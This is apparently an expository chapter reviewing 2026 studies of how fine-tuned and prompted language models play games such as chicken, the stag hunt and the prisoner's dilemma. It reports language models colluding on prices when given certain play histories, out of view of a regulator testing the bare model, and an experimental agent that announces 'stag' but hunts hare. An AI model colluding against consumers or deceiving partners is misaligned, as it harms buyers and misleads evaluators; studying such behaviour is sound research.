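A Q-learner is hard to move to a new game because its table has entries only for the old one. A language model can read any payoff table, so Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) used language models in *Strategy, Not Payoffs* to measure how training on one game affects choices in others. They fine-tuned 49 models of at most 3 billion parameters on each of 15 games separately, then tested all 735 resulting models on every game.

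The training was supervised. For each of 20,000 examples per game, a program drew random payoffs that fitted the game, calculated a Nash equilibrium and sampled an action from it as the correct answer. If a game had several equilibria, as the stag hunt and chicken do, the program used the mixed one. The prompt described the payoffs without naming the game and labelled the actions with random letters.

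A model's error is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the equilibrium. The transfer score compares the errors before and after fine-tuning on another game:

transfer score = ln[ (error before + 0.003) / (error after + 0.003) ]

If training on chicken reduced a model's error in the stag hunt from 0.25 to 0.05, the score would be about 1.56. A negative score means the training made the model worse at the other game.

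The pair of training and test games explained 77.1% of the variation in transfer scores, and the model explained 2.8%. The remaining 20.1% came from models responding differently to particular pairs. Of the variation explained by the pair, the training game alone accounted for 21.5%, the test game alone for 15.0%, and the combination of the two for 63.5%. The confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 18% to 73%.

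The three best games to train on were chicken, pure coordination and a market-entry game. The three worst were Bertrand pricing, the trust game and Harmony, in which cooperation is always the better choice.

Caiata and colleagues tried to predict transfer from two properties of each game. The first, equilibrium entropy, measures how evenly the equilibrium spreads its probability over the n available actions:

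H = −(1/ln n) Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The first measure is 0 if the equilibrium always picks the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The second, best-response switching, uses the same formula but replaces π(a) with the share of the opponent's actions to which a is the best reply. It is 0 if one action is always best. The table gives both measures for some of the payoffs used earlier and for the paper's Bertrand game.

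| Game | Equilibrium used as the target | Entropy | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, S = 0 | Hunt 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Stag hunt, S = −10 | Hunt 92% | 0.41 | 1 |
| Chicken, payoffs 3, 1, 4, 0 | Swerve 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Chicken, crash costs 100 | Swerve 99% | 0.08 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Bertrand, three prices | Charge cost 100% | 0 | 0.58 |

The stag hunt and chicken have the same switching value because the measure records only that the best reply changes, not whether an agent should match its partner's action or do the opposite. The paper averages each measure over many random versions of a game, so each game has one entropy value and one switching value.

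Predictions from the two measures were more accurate than a baseline that used only which games were involved, even for a game left out of the data used to make the predictions. Predictions from the raw payoffs R, S, T and P did not beat the baseline. But the baseline was weak because it had no data on the left-out game. It also added a separate effect for each training game and each test game, so it couldn't represent the combinations of training and test game that mattered most. Caiata and colleagues also used the results for left-out games to choose a setting of their prediction method, which may make the predictions look slightly more accurate than they are.

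The two measures miss a difference between Harmony and the prisoner's dilemma. Both games have values of 0 and 0, because one action is always best in each, but training on either game did not help with the other. There was also no transfer in either direction between Harmony and two other games in which defection is always best, although those two and the prisoner's dilemma transferred to one another very well. A model that had learned to look for an action that is always best would have done well in all four games.

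The models may have learned a simpler rule, such as picking the action that has the higher payoff when the two players choose differently. This rule picks defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the two similar games and Harmony, because T is greater than S in all four. Defection is always best in the first three, but it is the wrong answer in Harmony.

Another shortcut may explain why some games were good training. In pure coordination, the two actions are interchangeable and the target is always 50:50, so a model can get it exactly right by ignoring the payoffs and choosing at random. The same answer limits error in other two-action games, where 50:50 never has an error above 0.25 but a confident wrong answer has an error of 1. Some of the measured transfer may therefore come from models learning to hedge.

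We also can't learn much about joint hunting from the stag hunt results. At S = 0, a model that always hunts and one that always forages both have an error of 0.25, because the target is halfway between them. The target probability of hunting also rises as hunting alone becomes more dangerous, from 50% at S = 0 to 92% at S = −10. This probability would leave a partner indifferent, but people in the experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues generally hunted less when q* was higher. Gradient learners don't stay at the mixed equilibrium either.

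The paper's Bertrand game is a poor model of pricing because two firms that both choose the game's low price lose money, whereas the kettle shops still made a profit at a price of 19.

The models never played one another, received no rewards and made each choice only once. The 77.1% measures how small models respond to supervised training when all of them train on the same targets. We can't infer from it what two independent learners would carry over from chicken to the stag hunt.

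### Accidents and intentions

A better way of judging a partner can also help in one game and make little difference in another. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies repeated games in which each player's chosen action flips to the other action with probability ε. One type of agent treats its partner's intention as hidden and estimates the probability that a defection was accidental. The other type assumes every action was intended. Both use active inference, a method from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions partly for their reward and partly for what it can learn from them.

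If an agent believes that its partner intends to cooperate with probability p, the chance that an observed defection was an accident is

εp / ( εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p) )

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents at 10% noise had learned a p of about 0.91 after mutual cooperation. With that value, the formula gives a 52% chance that a defection was an accident, just enough to forgive a single defection. At 15% noise, p had fallen to 0.76 and the chance of an accident was only 36%.

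Two agents that inferred intentions cooperated with each other in about 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Once one had retaliated on purpose, its partner was right to see the next defection as hostile, and both became more suspicious. Cooperation did not collapse in this way against tit-for-tat, whose rule doesn't change. Mahadew and Shock report that the intention-inferring agent kept an advantage over the face-value agent against tit-for-tat until noise was very high, but in their tuning runs the two types scored almost the same, with 2.57 points per round each at 10% noise.

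The advantage largely disappeared in a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Two copies of either type cooperated less as noise increased, but cooperation did not collapse suddenly. Mahadew and Shock explain that nobody in the stag hunt gains by exploiting a cooperator, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

Their stag hunt was also mild, with q* at 50% and little to lose by hunting alone. Reading a partner correctly might matter more in a riskier game, but noise can also make hunting the worse choice. In the earlier stag hunt with S = −10, q* is 92%, so once noise exceeds about 8%, even a partner that always intends to hunt does so too rarely. Foraging is then better even for an agent that knows its partner's intentions perfectly.

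The comparison in both games also favours the agent that infers intentions, because only that agent had access to the true noise level. An agent used outside these experiments would have to estimate it.

Ganguly and colleagues claim in *The Price of Paranoia* that their damping method enlarges the basin of cooperation in any symmetric coordination game. But all three games in their list of predictions, including the one labelled "Chicken", have stag hunt payoffs, so the paper provides no evidence about chicken.

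### Language models in high-stakes scenarios

The agents in earlier sections had no information about a game beyond its observations and rewards. Language models have been trained on text about arms races, hospitals and elections, and their choices may reflect ideas about what a decent person would do. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios based on entries in the AI Risk Repository.

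In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister would most like to build while the rival holds back, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

Each model played both sides of every scenario once, without communicating. Its score is the share of scenarios in which the two choices gave the highest total payoff. The models' average score was 61%.

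| Game | Scenarios | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but, unlike in the coordination game, they disagree about which one.

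Some models scored well in one game and poorly in another. Qwen3 8B tied for the highest score in the stag hunt (85%) but had the lowest in chicken (36%). Gemini 3 Flash also scored 85% in the stag hunt but only 18% in the prisoner's dilemma. All the models date from late 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are already out of date.

In chicken, two drivers who both swerve often have the same total payoff as a pair in which only one swerves, so the score can count either outcome as a success. It also ignores how the drivers split the payoff.

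Testing a model against a copy of itself hides some failures, because the two copies tend to reason alike. Scores were 6 points lower on average when different models met, and the most cooperative models' scores fell most. In the stag hunt, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% and GPT-5.2 scored 31%. If each makes the same choice in both roles, they can hunt stag together in at most 31% of scenarios.

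The wording of the scenario had a large effect. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 points on average. Several models fell by 15 to 30 points, while others hardly changed. With only the payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered scores by about 10 points, so some models had coordinated by picking the first option.

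GPT-5.1 matched each risk to a game, wrote and filtered the scenarios, and was also one of the models tested. Two people classified a sample of 30 scenarios by game and agreed on 26, which suggests that the scenarios are fairly clear. Their agreement does not show how often real decisions have these payoffs.

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether changes to the prompt could improve the outcomes of six models. Adding a trusted mediator that recommends an action to each side worked best, raising the average score by 31 points. In chicken, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with binding contracts, as models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. A player who learns that its partner will cooperate has reason to hunt the stag in the stag hunt but to go straight in chicken, so the same safety measure can have opposite effects in the two games.

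### A stag hunt with an unreliable member

In the stag hunt, a message helps only if the players can rely on it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested this with four language models over five rounds. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. An agent then got 3 if it hunted hare, 10 if all four hunted stag, and 0 if it hunted stag and anyone else did not. If each of the other three independently hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when 10q³ is greater than 3, so q has to be above about 67%.

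In some trials, one member always announced "stag" but hunted hare. The table shows how often the other members chose stag in each round, averaged over 20 trials.

| Unreliable member | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

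With no unreliable member, all four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. When one member always hunted hare, this necessarily fell to 0%. The other three still chose stag half the time over the five rounds, even though each could see that the same member had broken its word. They averaged 1.5 points per round, when they could have had 3 by always hunting hare.

With the half-reliable member, giving up on stag was not clearly right. If the other three had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 points per round, compared with 3 for hare. They averaged 2.4 because each hunted stag less often after failed hunts. At the start, the agents had no information about how often the unreliable member would defect, so they could not calculate that always hunting stag would earn more.

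El Mir and colleagues divide the models into those that usually switch to hare for good after a betrayal, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, and those that keep trying for stag, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. The models that switch earned 2.42 points per round, and those that keep trying earned 0.45. GPT-4o switched for good in all 27 relevant trials with four players but in only 10 of 27 with five or six, so a model's type seems to depend partly on the group it plays in, although El Mir and colleagues describe the types as stable.

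El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see. All four agents hunted together in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, and in 100% when the same limit applied but the prompt didn't explain it. They conclude that knowing about hidden messages makes agents suspicious. But the second prompt also left out the number of players, and this shorter prompt raised joint hunting from 70% to 100% even with no limit on messages. Part of the difference must therefore come from something other than the warning about hidden messages.

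### Language models that set prices

Luo and colleagues also ran their pricing game with language models. They gave GPT-5 mini different prompts and records of earlier play, then let pairs of these agents choose among four prices for 50 rounds. Without a record of earlier play or advice on strategy, the model usually charged the competitive price.

Two other versions supported near-monopoly profits in equilibrium. One had a record of playing tit-for-tat and advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had no advice but a record of playing a robust colluding Q-learner. The first could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price, whereas the second returned to competitive prices soon after a rival cut its price.

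An authority that tested the bare model would therefore have seen mostly competitive prices, even though the same model could collude with the right history in its prompt. Results can also change when a provider replaces a model. Sara Fish and co-authors found collusion between language models in 2024, but Luo and colleagues could not reproduce it with similar prompts. The original models were no longer available, and the newer ones behaved differently. Luo and colleagues' own positive result comes from only 50 rounds and four prices, so it may be just as sensitive to the details.

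### What a prompted choice shows about a trained policy

A prompted model has not learned its choice from the payoffs of the game it is playing. If a developer then trains it on those payoffs, the prompted choice is only a starting point, and how much that starting point matters depends on the game.

Suppose two copies of a model each hunt stag 70% of the time when prompted, then learn independently by following the gradient of their own rewards. In the stag hunt with S = 0, they start above the 50% threshold and learn to hunt. With S = −10, the threshold is 92%, so they learn to forage. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they would learn to defect even if they started by cooperating 98% of the time.

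In chicken with a crash cost of 100, two models that go straight only 0.1% of the time look very safe. But each would gain by going straight more often, and if they were trained on their own rewards, a small difference between them would eventually lead one to go straight and the other to swerve. A high benchmark score in chicken is therefore weak evidence about how the models would behave after such training.

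We also can't predict prompted behaviour from a trained policy. A Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma receives only states and payoffs, so it can't treat a decision about weapons differently from one about household goods. Language models clearly respond to such differences, since they defected far more in the same kind of game when it was presented without a story.

Prompted choices are more informative when the model will also act from a prompt in deployment, as many language-model agents do. But a single choice shows only what the model does in one situation, and punishment and recovery depend on what it would do in many others. Luo and colleagues estimated a fuller policy by asking the model for a price 16 times after each possible pair of last prices, then calculated a rival's best reply to it. With four prices, that takes 256 queries. The estimated policy is still an approximation because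 it depends only on the last round, while the model's prompt contains the whole history.
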